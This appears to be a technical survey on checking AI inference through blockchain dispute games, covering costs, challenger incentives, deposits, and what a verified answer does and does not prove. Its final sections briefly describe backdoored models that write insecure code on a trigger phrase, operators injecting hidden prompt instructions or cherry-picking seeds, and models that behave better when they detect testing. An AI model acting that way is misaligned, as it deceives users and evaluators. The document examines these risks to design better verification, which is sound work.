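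The operator can prove that the disputed operation's output is correct or, as in TAO, that its error is within the limits of floating-point arithmetic. The referee then reads a proof instead of the matrix. Even a slow proof system can handle this, because one matrix multiplication is a tiny part of the inference.

One option is to ask a committee, whose members each download the matrix and rerun the operation. This takes the least work to build, but it replaces the referee's own check with a vote.

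For an exact game on Ethereum, the dot product seems the best choice because it adds little data and no new party to trust. If the game allows a tolerance, the proof and the committee are the only options left.

### The cost of an average answer

With the assumed rental price, one GPU-second costs about 0.056 cents, so that is the ordinary cost of a 1,000-token answer. The cost with auditing, as a multiple of this, is

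(1 + o)(1 + a) + F/n + pD

Here o is the slowdown from making results reproducible, and a is the share of answers that someone reruns. F is the fee for a commitment, and n is the number of answers it covers. The last term is the chance of a dispute, p, times its cost, D.

If the operator commits to each answer separately, the fee is the largest cost. At the assumed prices, 226,000 gas costs 68 cents, about 1,220 times as much as generating the answer. If one Merkle root covers 10,000 answers, the fee per answer falls to 12% of the computing cost. Each user then needs 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, to show that their answer belongs to the batch. A service with a million answers a day would post a root about every 14 minutes, so users would wait up to that long for a commitment to their answer.

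With batching, the choice of method matters more than the fee. The table's figures are for the case where a rerun costs as much as the original answer and nobody opens a dispute.

| Method | Slowdown | Computing cost with 5% of answers rerun | Total with 10,000 answers per commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepOps, for different types of GPU | 98% | 2.08 | 2.20 |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 34% | 1.41 | 1.53 |
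| EigenAI, with one fixed type of GPU | 1.8% | 1.07 | 1.19 |
| TAO, with a tolerance | 0.3% | 1.05 | 1.18 |

The slowdowns come from different models and machines, so small differences between rows mean little. Switching to FP32 would roughly double the figures for RepOps and TAO for a provider that normally serves the model in 16 bits.

Disputes add little cost if they are rare. If one answer in 100,000 led to a 23-round dispute, the average cost would rise by 0.16, which the losing party's deposit could cover.

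The audits require little computing because they leave most answers unchecked. Yao and colleagues calculate that if checkers miss 0.1% of the fraud they examine, a total checking rate of 5% catches a given false answer 4.995% of the time. If a challenger reran every answer instead, the total computing would be 2.04 times that of ordinary inference with EigenAI's method and 3.96 times with RepOps. With either method, the dispute game would then require as much computing as having two servers run every request using that method.

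On Bitcoin, an undisputed BitVM2 claim costs about $53, almost 100,000 times as much as generating the answer. Even if each claim covered a batch of a million answers, the fee would add nearly 10% to the cost of each answer. If someone challenged a batch, the protocol would need a way for the challenger to pick out one answer, or the operator would have to prove the whole batch.

### How long a dispute takes

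A round needs at least one transaction from each party. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, and Bitcoin adds one about every ten minutes. The table shows how long the search alone would take for the 1,000-token answer. The last column assumes that each party is allowed an hour per move and uses all of it.

| Search | Rounds | Ethereum, immediate replies | Bitcoin, immediate replies | One hour per move |
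|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 23 | 9 minutes | 8 hours | 46 hours |
| Twelve slices per round | 7 | 3 minutes | 2 hours | 14 hours |

The parties also need time to compute. In TAO's tests on BERT-large, the first round took longest because it covered the largest part of the graph. Going from two slices per round to about six cut the total time sharply, and using more made little further difference. Since a dishonest party has reason to delay, the time limit per move matters more than GPU speed.

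Most answers are never disputed, so their users wait only for the challenge window to close. *Fortytwo* (2025) gives a typical window of seven days for opML and concludes that the method is unsuitable for most practical applications. Virani also uses seven days, the figure for the Optimism rollup, but Conway and Yao's own proposal for opML was a window of less than ten minutes.

The seven-day window is a convention from rollups. A challenger already running the model can check a 1,000-token answer in seconds or minutes. The rest of the window is there in case the challenger is offline or can't get a transaction into a block. A service could therefore choose a short window when little money depends on the answer and a long one when a lot does.

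### Comparison with the alternatives

The table compares the methods for a single answer, counting an ordinary run as 1. It excludes blockchain fees and assumes that auditors pick 5% of answers at random for the dispute game and the spot checks.

| Method | Total computing | Wait for a final result | Chance of catching one false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute game | 1.05 to 2.08 | Challenge window, from minutes to seven days | About 5%, plus any voluntary challenges |
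| Constant replication | 2 to 3, plus any slowdown for exact results | Until the slowest server finishes | Near certain if enough servers are honest |
| Cryptographic proof | 42 to 51, from Solberg's measurements | About a minute and a half for 4,096 tokens | Near certain if the proof software is sound |
| Spot check in a single pass | 1.01 to 1.02 | None | 5% at most |

Replication needs a way to decide which server is right. Yao and colleagues argue that a plain majority vote fails when honest servers' results differ slightly, so the servers would need exact results and refereed delegation. With RepOps, two servers cost about four times as much as one ordinary run, which is consistent with Arun and colleagues' estimate of less than ten times.

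*VeriLLM* (2025) aims to reduce the computation that replication requires. Several verifiers check each answer in a single pass, using the known text and the intermediate states the operator recorded. Verifiers might approve answers without doing the work, so a smart contract requires them to submit randomly chosen numbers from their tensors. The work this test takes depends on the number of samples, not on the size of the tensors. The paper argues that a single honest verifier can prove any deviation, but the contract accepts an answer when at least half the verifiers approve it, so an honest minority must rely on an appeal to a larger committee.

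A proof takes far more computing than the other methods, but it is no longer expensive. At Sable's rate of 44 tokens per second, proving 1,000 tokens takes about 23 seconds on one GPU and costs 1.3 cents at the assumed price. That rate is for a model four times the size of Qwen3-8B. Short texts take somewhat longer per token. A separate Ethereum commitment costs about 50 times as much as this proof. For an answer that decides a $100 payment, a user who can check a proof directly has little reason to prefer a dispute game on cost alone.

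Dispute games have the advantage when there are many low-value answers, even a cent per answer is too expensive, and an operator would have to cheat often to gain anything. Spot checks are even cheaper, if nobody has to lose a deposit when a check fails.

### Larger models and longer runs

Qwen3-8B appears to be the largest language model with a published measurement of a complete dispute, which covered one forward pass. Conway and Yao ran a dispute on a slightly smaller model, and Gensyn ran larger models reproducibly but without a dispute. *Fortytwo* reports that ORA, the company behind opML, has processed millions of inferences on its blockchain service without a successful attack. This shows that people use the service, but not how many answers anyone checked or disputed.

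A model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 GB in 16-bit numbers, so a challenger needs at least ten GPUs with 80 GB each just to hold it. Loading the weights to check one answer would take far longer than the check, so challengers would have to keep the machines running or collect answers and check many at once. Splitting every tensor operation across eight GPUs makes the list of operations eight times as long, which adds only three rounds to the search, and makes the matrix at the last step one-eighth the size. But the parties must fix the order in which the GPUs combine their partial sums.

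In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few experts (separate blocks of weights), so a rerun takes much less arithmetic than running every expert would. The challenger still needs memory for all the weights.

The choice of expert also complicates the dispute. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that Verde assumes a circuit of fixed size, but here the path depends on the token. The operator could list every expert in the graph and mark the unused ones as skipped, which would add at most seven rounds for 128 experts. If the check allows a tolerance, a tiny rounding difference can send a token to another expert and change everything after it. Yao and colleagues would apply their tie-break rule here too, with the same weakness it has for tokens.

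Lower numerical precision makes every part of the exact game smaller. With 4-bit weights, the 67 MB matrix shrinks to about 8 MB, which still fills two Bitcoin blocks. Gate counts fall by a larger factor. Scaling down Archer and colleagues' published integer circuits gives about 440 gates for an 8-bit multiplication and 190 for a 32-bit addition. Together, that is about 25 times fewer gates than in floating point, and the original BitVM's setup for one pass would fall from 250 petabytes to about 10. But lower precision also makes tolerances harder to use.

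An AI agent may generate a million tokens while it searches the web, runs programs and reads the results. Finding the disputed token takes 20 rounds, compared with 10 for a 1,000-token answer, and the whole dispute uses about 3.9 million gas, 29% more than for the shorter answer. At the assumed prices, the run costs at least 56 cents, and more if the agent keeps rereading a long history. A separate 68-cent commitment is then affordable, and batching matters much less.

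Rerunning the agent is the harder part of the audit. The operator has to record every web page and program output the agent received, because a challenger who fetches them again may get something different. An agent that writes 50 tokens per second takes more than five hours to write a million, and a challenger who regenerates them one at a time takes just as long. With the recorded text, the challenger can divide the run into segments and check them in parallel, as long as the challenger's software produces the same bits whether it processes tokens in parallel or one at a time.

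Yao and colleagues point out that a dispute need not invalidate the whole run, because the search finds the earliest wrong step and everything before it can stand. But an agent usually acts on each step before anyone has checked it. Virani describes an agent that manages a $50,000 position in a financial market. If it sells because of a false output, the trade may settle long before a seven-day challenge window closes, and a successful challenge would win the operator's deposit without reversing the sale.

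## Who must be honest, able and willing to check

The cost estimates assume that someone reruns 5% of the answers and objects to the false ones. That person needs the model, the input, suitable hardware and a reason to spend money on checking. The papers on dispute games call this person an honest challenger and assume that an honest challenger always reruns the answer and replies on time, so "honest" also covers being able and willing to check.

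### What each system assumes

| System | Who must be honest | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| BitVM2 | One challenger while a claim is open, and one signer at setup | A false claim becomes final, or the signers steal the coins |
| opML | The operator or one challenger | A false answer becomes final |
| Verde | One of the providers that ran the model | The client accepts a false answer |
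| TAO | The operator or one challenger, and most of the committee if it votes | A false answer becomes final, or an honest operator loses its deposit |

All four systems also need honest replies to reach the referee before the deadline. Woll and colleagues assume that Bitcoin confirms every honest party's transaction within a known time. Conway and colleagues assume that challengers can always reach the smart contract. *BoLD*, the protocol for disputes with several competing claims, makes a weaker assumption, that an attacker can block honest transactions on Ethereum only for a limited total time, which it conservatively estimates at about a week.

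Verde relies least on volunteers, because the client hires at least two providers to run the model from the start. Arun and colleagues leave open how much to pay them for the original run and for taking part in a dispute. In the other three systems, an answer can become final without anyone rerunning the computation.

### Ten challengers and the 99.9% figure

Conway and colleagues calculate how safe opML would be with ten challengers, each with a 50% chance of being dishonest. The chance that at least one is honest is

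1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 99.9%

Under the same assumptions, honest challengers would form a majority only 38% of the time, so a majority vote would be much less safe.

This calculation assumes that the ten challengers are independent, each with a 50% chance of being dishonest. Suppose instead that the chance of dishonesty is the same for everyone in a group but differs between groups, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. The average is still 50%, but all ten are dishonest in one group out of 11. The chance that at least one is honest falls from 99.9% to 90.9%, and a group with no honest challenger becomes 93 times as likely.

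Challengers can fail together for ordinary reasons. Arun and colleagues mention providers that rent from the same data center. Challengers may also run the same faulty software, or one person may register ten accounts.

The 99.9% chance also depends on every honest challenger checking every answer. If each honest challenger checks only a random tenth of the answers, each of the ten challengers has a 5% chance of being honest and checking a given answer, and together they have a 40% chance of catching a false one. Whether challengers have a reason to check matters more than how many there are.

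### The verifier's dilemma

Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, describes the basic problem, known as the verifier's dilemma. Challengers earn a reward only when they find an error, so if operators never cheat, checking only costs money. But if nobody checks, operators can cheat safely.

Conway and colleagues treat checking as a game between an operator and one challenger. Running the model costs either of them C. An operator that cheats unnoticed gains B, and one that gets caught loses its deposit S. The challenger earns a reward R for catching a cheat and loses L if a false answer stands.

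| | Operator cheats | Operator is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger checks | Challenger gets R − C, operator loses S | Each pays C |
| Challenger does not check | Challenger loses L, operator gains B | Challenger gets 0, operator pays C |

Neither party has a single best choice, because each wants to respond to what the other does. The only stable outcome is for both to act at random, at rates that leave the other indifferent. Suppose the operator cheats with probability p. The challenger expects pR − C from checking and −pL from not checking. These are equal when

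p = C/(R + L)

Suppose the challenger checks with probability q. The operator expects (1 − q)B − qS from cheating and −C from honest work. These are equal when

q = (B + C)/(B + S)

Conway and colleagues' theorem prints R + S in the second denominator, but their proof correctly derives B + S.

For example, suppose a run costs $0.001, the reward is $1 and the deposit is $2. The challenger loses nothing if a false answer stands, and the operator gains $0.001 by cheating. The probability that the operator cheats and the probability that the challenger checks are then both about 0.1%. Out of a million answers, about 1,000 would be false, and the challenger would catch one of them.

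Under these formulas, a larger deposit does not by itself reduce cheating. With a deposit of $20 and the same reward, the operator would still cheat on 0.1% of answers, while the challenger would check only a tenth as often. A reward of $10 would reduce cheating to 0.01%. The deposit helps mainly because it can pay for a larger reward. Cheating also falls when checking costs less, as it does for short answers from small models.

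Real challengers don't calculate probabilities this exactly, and some would check on principle. But Arbitrum's documentation reports a similar result from a more detailed model of rollups. In that model, the only equilibrium is a random one unless checking is paid, in which case there can be a stable outcome that does not depend on chance.

### Attention challenges

opML's proposed solution is to penalize challengers who do not check. Arbitrum's developers came up with this method, called an attention challenge. In opML it works as follows.

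1. The operator posts a hash of its own address and the result, keeping the result secret.
2. Each challenger runs the model and hashes its own address together with the result. If the hash is below a fixed threshold, the challenger must respond before a deadline. Only someone who knows the result can tell whether they have to.
3. The operator reveals the result, and anyone can dispute it as usual.
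4. If the result stands, the operator can report challengers who should have responded and did not, or who responded wrongly. Each pays a penalty G. Half goes to the operator and the protocol destroys the rest.

Let t be the probability that a given challenger has to respond. Compared with doing nothing, checking gains the challenger

p(R + L) + tG − C

If tG is greater than C, a challenger can expect to profit from checking even when the operator never cheats. Every rational challenger therefore checks, which makes cheating unprofitable.

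Conway and colleagues give an example with C = $0.001, t = 0.1% and G = $1. Here tG equals C, but the theorem requires tG to exceed C, so it does not apply. A challenger who expects an honest operator would be indifferent between checking and not checking. A penalty of $1.10 would meet the condition and raise the cost of the mechanism from $0.002 to $0.0021 per request.

That cost covers $0.001 in lost interest on the challenger's $1 and an average of $0.001 in transaction fees. It leaves out the larger effect of requiring every challenger to rerun every answer. With ten challengers, each request would cost about $0.03 for reruns, interest and fees, compared with $0.001 to generate the answer. This gives up the main saving of an optimistic system. The protocol could assign each answer to only one or two challengers, but then at least one of those assigned would have to be honest.

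An attention challenge tests whether a challenger knows the result, which it could learn from another challenger without running the model. A short result is also easy to guess. If the answer is "yes" or "no", a lazy challenger can hash each word with the operator's public address and see which matches the posted hash. Hashing the full final state of the computation, including the model's internal values, would prevent such guessing. Attention challenges also require exact results, since honest challengers whose results differ in the last digit would get different hashes and might be penalized.

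Truebit instead deals with the dilemma by making operators occasionally post a false result on purpose, so that challengers have something to find, as *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) describes. If one answer in 10,000 were a planted error and a check cost $0.001, a reward of more than $10 would make checking worthwhile for a lone challenger. *Proof of Diligence* (2024) discusses a newer attention game that calculates the best number of challengers, but notes that its security is only probabilistic.

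Deployed rollups mostly do not use such methods. Arbitrum's protocol does not pay people to check, and its documentation mentions attention challenges only as a possible future addition. The protocol instead relies on people checking because a false claim could lose money for everyone who has funds on the rollup. An AI service lacks this protection, because a false answer usually harms only the customer who asked for it.

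### How large the deposit must be

Yao and colleagues include paid random audits in TAO, so that checking continues even if no one volunteers. They also work out how large a penalty is needed. Let d be the chance of catching a false answer and e the chance of convicting an honest operator. Honest work pays better than running a cheaper model if

penalty > saving/(d − e)

If a dishonest operator is penalized 5% of the time (d = 5%) and an honest one never is (e = 0), the penalty must be more than 20 times what the operator saves by cheating. If e is 1%, it must be more than 25 times the saving. If honest operators are penalized as often as dishonest ones, no penalty is large enough to deter cheating.

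For a 1,000-token answer that costs 0.056 cents to generate, a smaller model might save 0.05 cents. The penalty then only has to exceed one cent. But it must also cover the challenger's costs, which for cheap answers are far larger than the operator's saving. If a challenger pays the whole $9 Ethereum fee for a dispute and receives half the penalty, the penalty must exceed $18.

One deposit may also have to cover many answers. A service that gives a million answers a day and has a seven-day challenge window has seven million answers open to dispute at any time. An operator that used the smaller model for all of them would save $3,500, so an $18 deposit would not deter it.

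Yao and colleagues count both paid audits and voluntary challenges when they calculate d. Voluntary challenges are unreliable because they become less frequent when operators seem honest (the verifier's dilemma). A cautious designer would therefore count only paid audits when setting the deposit.

Payments to auditors can also bias their verdicts. Members of TAO's audit committee receive a fee if they clear the operator and a share of the penalty if they convict it. If the penalty is $18 and a committee of seven splits 30% of it equally, each member gets 77 cents for a conviction. If the ordinary fee is only a few cents, members have an incentive to convict an honest operator. Paying the same amount for either verdict would remove that incentive.

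### When a false answer is worth a lot

The penalty formula covers an operator that cheats to save computing. Yao and colleagues separately consider targeted cheating, in which the operator falsifies a particular answer. They assume that this costs far more than the operator earns from the task and is therefore never profitable. They base this assumption on their experiments, in which attempts to alter an answer within the measured thresholds failed.

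However, an operator can ignore the thresholds, post an obviously false answer and hope that nobody reruns it. If checkers rerun 5% of answers, this works 95% of the time and costs the operator almost nothing.

The assumption also leaves out what the operator can gain elsewhere. Yao and colleagues mention manipulated data that steers advertisements toward irrelevant products, and an advertiser might pay for that. If a false answer is worth $1,000 to the operator, the penalty must exceed about $20,000 when someone checks 5% of answers, but only $1,000 when someone checks every answer of this kind. Since a rerun may cost less than a cent, checking all high-value answers makes more sense than demanding large deposits. The customer who relies on the answer has the strongest reason to pay for the check.

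### Making sure the honest challenger gets paid

A reward encourages checking only if honest challengers can expect to receive it. In *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025) model a dispute in which fewer than half of the challengers secretly work with the operator. They show that honest challengers often can't expect the reward when only one challenger can win.

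If the operator sells priority for challenges, its accomplice can outbid everyone, because the payment goes back to the operator. If the people who assemble blocks sell priority, competing challengers bid away nearly the whole reward. Either way, honest challengers do not recover the cost of finding the error. Choosing at random among challengers who object at the same time is fairer, but each of N challengers wins only one time in N, so the reward must be at least N times the cost of finding the error, plus the cost of one dispute.

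Lee and colleagues recommend splitting the reward equally among everyone who submits a valid challenge, so that challengers don't have to race each other. Suppose 20 challengers each have costs of $50, and the operator's deposit is $10,000. The protocol must pay out at least 10% of the deposit to cover their costs. If up to half of the challengers may be working with the operator, and a cheating operator must lose at least 80% of the deposit, the protocol can pay out at most 40% and must destroy the rest. The deposit still has to grow with the number of challengers, as it does when the winner is random.

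Their model covers a single challenge with no further rounds. They argue that the same problems arise at every stage of a longer dispute.

### Delaying attacks and BoLD

An attacker can also harm an honest party by prolonging a dispute that the attacker will eventually lose. In the version of Arbitrum launched in 2020, each party could take part in only one dispute at a time. An attacker with N deposits could stake one on a false result and the others on the true one. The party backing the false result would dispute its own accomplices before facing an honest party, and each accomplice would use up its time and then lose on purpose. This could delay the result by about 2N challenge periods, or about 20 weeks with ten deposits and one-week periods. Arbitrum therefore allowed only a fixed list of well-known parties to take part.

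The confederates could back the true result and still lose because they had committed only to the final state, so they could post a false state during the search. In BoLD, each party commits to the entire sequence of states with one Merkle root. Every later step in the search must match that root, so no one can post a false state while defending a true claim. Anyone can continue the defense of the true claim from where another party left off, even if that party was dishonest or went offline. The honest side needs only one deposit for its main claim, however many people join it.

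BoLD also runs the disputes in parallel. Each claim has a timer that runs while the claim is unopposed, and the smart contract uses the timers to decide which claim wins. The process takes at most two challenge periods, no matter how many deposits the attacker makes. Arbitrum's *A gentle introduction* gives the challenge period as about 6.4 days and adds two days in which a Security Council can intervene, so the longest dispute would last about 15 days.

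Attackers must also pay more than defenders. Arbitrum's documentation recommends a deposit of 3,600 ether ($10.8 million at $3,000 per ether) to post a result, and deposits of 555 and 79 ether for the later stages of a dispute. Defenders can pool their money. Arbitrum estimates that an attacker would have to spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders spend. Honest parties get their deposits back and can share a bounty of 1% of what the attacker loses.

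These deposits are large because one dispute delays withdrawals for everyone. In October 2024 the rollup held about $3.4 billion, and at 5% annual interest an extra week would have cost its users about $3.27 million. Delaying a $100 payment for an AI answer by a week costs about 10 cents at the same rate, so a far smaller deposit would be enough, provided a dispute over one answer doesn't delay payment for other answers that share its commitment.

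BoLD's method works only with exact results, because the contract treats parties with different Merkle roots as opponents. TAO's tolerance-based search would need another way to let honest challengers work together.

opML has no comparable protection. Conway and colleagues accept that a group of malicious challengers can force one dispute after another, so the longest delay grows with the size of the group. Their test dispute took 20 minutes. At that speed, 100 malicious challengers could delay an answer by about 33 hours, and each would lose a deposit.

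### Scheduling many disputes on Bitcoin

On Ethereum, a smart contract can set the next dispute based on earlier results. Bitcoin cannot do this, so the parties must sign transactions for every possible pairing in advance, as in the tournament Lerner and Futoransky (2025) designed in *BATTLE for Bitcoin*.

Operators with competing claims first face each other in a fixed bracket, and the loser of each match drops out. With 1,000 operators, the bracket has ten rounds, but the operators have to prepare for about 500,000 possible pairings. The surviving operator then faces one challenger, then two, then four, and so on, using the deposits it wins in each round to pay for the next. It can defeat 200 challengers in eight rounds without needing more money at the start.

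The design uses garbled circuits so parties need to post deposits only when a dispute begins. It also assumes that blocking a transaction past its deadline would cost an attacker more than the attacker could win. Lerner and Futoransky expect a bridge to have about 20 operators and 200 challengers. An AI service with one operator would not need the bracket but could use the second stage to protect the operator from a flood of false challenges.

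### The record on live rollups

Optimistic rollups are the largest practical test of dispute games. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), the three leading ones held more than $30 billion in February 2025. Since 12 February 2025, Arbitrum's main rollup has used BoLD, which opened disputes to anyone who can put down the deposit.

It is much less clear how often anyone has disputed a false claim on these systems. Arbitrum's guide to the economics of disputes explains who would pay whom after an attack, but discusses attacks only as hypothetical. The amounts at stake show that many people trust the design, but not how many people check each claim or how quickly they would respond to a false one.

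Even a complete absence of fraud would be hard to interpret, because deposits may have discouraged attackers or the operators may have been honest anyway. For several years, Arbitrum also admitted only parties with reputations to lose. *Looking for Attention* (2025) argues that better dispute protocols help only if at least one attentive challenger is ready to start a dispute. The record is even weaker evidence for AI services, where challengers need GPUs and have less of their own money at risk.

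### Secret weights and private prompts

Anyone with suitable hardware can challenge an open model's answer to a public prompt. Most commercial use is different, because a company may keep its weights secret and a customer's prompt may contain medical records or business plans. Even the customer cannot challenge an answer if the weights are secret. If only the prompt is private, the possible challengers are the customer, the operator and anyone they choose to tell.

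A customer who uses an open model can rerun the answer on a rented GPU. Renting one for an hour costs an assumed $2, which is a lot for checking one answer that cost a fraction of a cent, but reasonable for checking a thousand answers or one important one. A model with 400 billion parameters needs at least ten GPUs, which raises the price to at least $20 an hour. Customers could share this cost by hiring a common challenger, but they would have to show it their prompts.

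A dispute can also reveal private data, because everyone can see what the parties send to the referee on a public blockchain. If the disputed tensor operation is near the beginning of the model, its input may reveal words from the prompt. Posting one column of a weight matrix exposes 4,096 weights, a tiny part of a large model, but repeated disputes would expose more. A hash can reveal a short prompt, because anyone can hash likely prompts and look for a match. Adding a secret random number to the prompt before hashing prevents this.

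Yao and colleagues say TAO suits open models or regulated settings where authorized parties can rerun the model. They suggest that an intermediary, bound by regulation or contract, could check the service while keeping its data confidential. Such permissioned auditors could get access to the weights, keep suitable hardware running, and receive a regular fee whether or not they found errors.

A small group can be enough if its members are reliable. Three auditors who are each honest with 90% probability give the same 99.9% chance of at least one honest checker as opML's ten challengers at 50%. But this calculation also assumes that each auditor's honesty is independent of the others', which is doubtful if the operator chooses and pays all three. A regulator or a group of customers could select the auditors instead, and the operator would pay into a common fund.

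The public would still have to trust that the auditors did their work, but a regulator could test this by planting errors. If the regulator planted 20 false answers without telling the auditors, an auditor who checked only half of the answers would have about a one in a million chance of catching all 20. The operator would have to cooperate without warning the auditors, and correct the false answers before customers relied on them.

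Permissioned auditing therefore looks like the most practical form of dispute game for closed models, unless the operator can provide cryptographic proofs or attested hardware. It gives up the openness that made BitVM2 attractive, since the public can no longer check for itself. Arbitrum's history suggests this can be acceptable, because a short list of known parties guarded billions of dollars there for years.

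### Choosing the referee

A client, a regulator and a blockchain can all act as referee, but they differ in what they can keep private and what they can enforce.

| | Client | Regulator | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data it can check | A full tensor operation | A full tensor operation | One instruction, a small calculation or a short proof |
| Who sees the disputed data | The client | The regulator's staff | Everyone |
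| What it can enforce | Refusal to pay or to use the operator again | Fines, orders and access to records | Loss of a deposit |
| Main risk | It may lie about the result to avoid paying | It may be slow, biased or out of reach in another country | An attacker may delay replies, and fees may exceed the value of the answer |

If a client only wants to know which answer to use, it is the best referee because it has no reason to deceive itself. If the parties sign their messages, the client can keep them as evidence. A court could then use the signed claims and the disputed step to confirm who was wrong without running the whole model.

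A regulator suits closed models and cases where a false answer could harm people other than the client. It can require an operator to hand over data and can impose penalties larger than any deposit. It doesn't need the operator's GPUs or a large technical staff to rule on a dispute. If confidentiality rules allowed, other experts could check the ruling from the same small amount of data, which would make bias easier to detect than in an ordinary investigation.

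Yao and colleagues used Ethereum because it provides a reliable record, fair deadlines and automatic control of deposits. These features matter when the parties are strangers, live under different legal systems, or can't agree on a person or institution to hold the money. A blockchain is also the natural choice when a smart contract already uses the answer, for example to release a payment.

If a customer and an operator already have an enforceable contract, a blockchain adds little, because signed receipts and an agreed arbitrator can serve the same purpose with lower fees and more privacy. Bitcoin is useful in even fewer cases than Ethereum, mainly when the money at stake is already on Bitcoin and the parties do not want anyone else to hold it.

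## What a result that survives challenge shows about an AI system

When the challenge window closes without a successful dispute, the operator's claim becomes final. Under the commitment that Yao and colleagues use in TAO, the operator claims that running the committed weights and graph on the committed input, with the stated device type, kernels and number format, gives the committed output. The outputs must match to within the published thresholds or, in an exact game, bit for bit. A final result supports the claim only if someone who had the weights, the input and suitable hardware checked it and could have objected in time.

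*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) calls this kind of guarantee verifiable inference. It uses a separate term, verifiable testing, for showing that a reported score came from a stated model, test set and procedure. Users and regulators often want to know things that neither guarantee covers.

### What does not follow from a verified answer

A result that survives challenge may still be false. If a model outputs a made-up court case, every exact rerun will produce the same one, and every honest challenger will confirm that the model computed it correctly.

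The model may also be unsafe. A commitment fixes the weights without revealing what they do. If a developer has trained a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, running it correctly on such a prompt will produce that code, and the operator will win any dispute over it.

The input may not be the one the user sent. An operator can add a hidden instruction to the prompt, commit to the altered prompt, and defend the result. To prevent this, the user can sign the request together with a single-use random number, and the operator can include the signature in its commitment. The user also needs the prompt template and any standing instructions to rebuild the text the model received.

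The user's random number should also determine the seed. Otherwise, the operator can generate many answers to the same prompt, all correctly computed, and return the one it prefers. If one answer in 1,000 recommends a particular product, 1,000 attempts with different seeds have about a 63% chance of producing at least one such answer.

A result that survives challenge does not rule out other work by the operator. The commitment covers only one computation, and the operator could have used the same machines to train a secret model an hour later.

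### Checking that the tested model is the deployed one

Suppose an evaluator tests a model before release and wants to know that customers later get the same one. The Merkle roots of the weights and graph can link the tested model to the one customers get, but the evaluator also has to control the order of events.

1. The developer commits to the weights, the graph and everything else that affects the answers, such as standing instructions, input filters and sampling settings.
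2. The evaluator chooses the questions and a random number that fixes the seeds.
3. The developer runs each question and commits to all the answers before it learns the score.
4. The evaluator reruns a sample of the answers and disputes any that don't match.
5. After release, the operator puts the same roots in every customer's receipt, so that anyone with access to the weights can dispute an answer from a different model.

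The developer must commit to a model before seeing the test questions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model could pass a cryptographic audit with over 99% accuracy and then score below 30% on fresh samples from the same source, even though the proofs were valid and the audited model was the one deployed. The paper found six of nine published certification methods at least partly vulnerable. Its remedy is test data independent of the model and its training data, which rules out public benchmarks and questions the developer has already seen.

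A developer that controls the seeds can also choose which run to report. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the best of 20 runs will typically score about 78%, and every answer in it would survive a challenge. If the evaluator fixes the seeds and the results are exact, every run gives the same answers, which removes that choice. If the check allows a tolerance, the developer can still choose between tokens that are nearly tied. The developer could also submit 20 slightly different models and release the one that happened to score highest, so the evaluator should count and publish all submissions.

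Checking the inference does not help if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than it would with customers, because the same weights produce the answers in both settings.

Keeping the questions secret is also difficult, because the developer has to see them to run them and can then train its next model on them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes security hardware that would hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator, and reveal only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined on existing hardware. With such a system the evaluator could reuse its questions, but both sides would have to trust the hardware.

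### Checking declared workloads under an agreement

Governments that agree to limit AI development would need to check one another's compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, divides this checking into four tasks. It considers only work on the scale of thousands of advanced chips running for several months. The right-hand column of the table applies the paper's division to reruns.

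| What inspectors must establish | What rerunning samples contributes |
|---|---|
| The declared work happened as stated | Direct evidence |
| The declared work followed the rules | Confirms which models and data to test |
| Known data centers did no other large-scale work | Limited evidence |
| Nobody has a large hidden data center | Nothing |

Inspectors can check the declared work by rerunning a random sample of records. If the operator has misreported a share p of them and the inspectors rerun k, the chance of finding at least one false record is

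1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya calculates that inspectors who sample 3,200 records would have about a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records, however many records there are. For each record, the operator could store a hash of one tensor from the end of the computation instead of every intermediate value.

Rerunning the sample would also take little computing. Cankaya assumes 6,000 tokens per record and a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. The plain arithmetic would keep about three server processors busy for a day, and emulating a GPU's rounding would take at least ten times as many. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, handles about 2 trillion tokens a day. The reruns would take about a hundred-thousandth of the computing needed for that traffic.

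Like any random audit, this method would probably miss a single forbidden run among millions of records. It also covers only inference, whereas some proposed agreements are mainly about training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) considers partial reruns as a way to let data centers continue permitted work under a ban on large training runs. Some training software still adds numbers in an unpredictable order, though deterministic alternatives exist.

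Baker and colleagues list another unsolved problem, how to detect code and data designed to fool a partial rerun. Exact reruns do not solve it.

If the inspected government denied a finding, a dispute game would let a neutral country rule on it without seeing the whole model.

### Undeclared computation

A government that wants to cheat will exploit whichever of the four tasks inspectors do worst. If inspectors check declared work thoroughly, it can leave the forbidden work out of its declaration.

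Exact reruns can expose some hidden work because batch size affects rounding in ordinary kernels. If the operator declares a batch of eight requests but actually ran nine, the rerun may not match. Cankaya found this signal unreliable. Neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, sometimes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. Batch-invariant kernels, which make disputes easier, remove the signal altogether.

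Work that runs separately from the declared requests does not affect their outputs, so inspectors need other evidence to detect it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device that would capture an AI cluster's network traffic, which inspectors could later compare with the operator's declarations.

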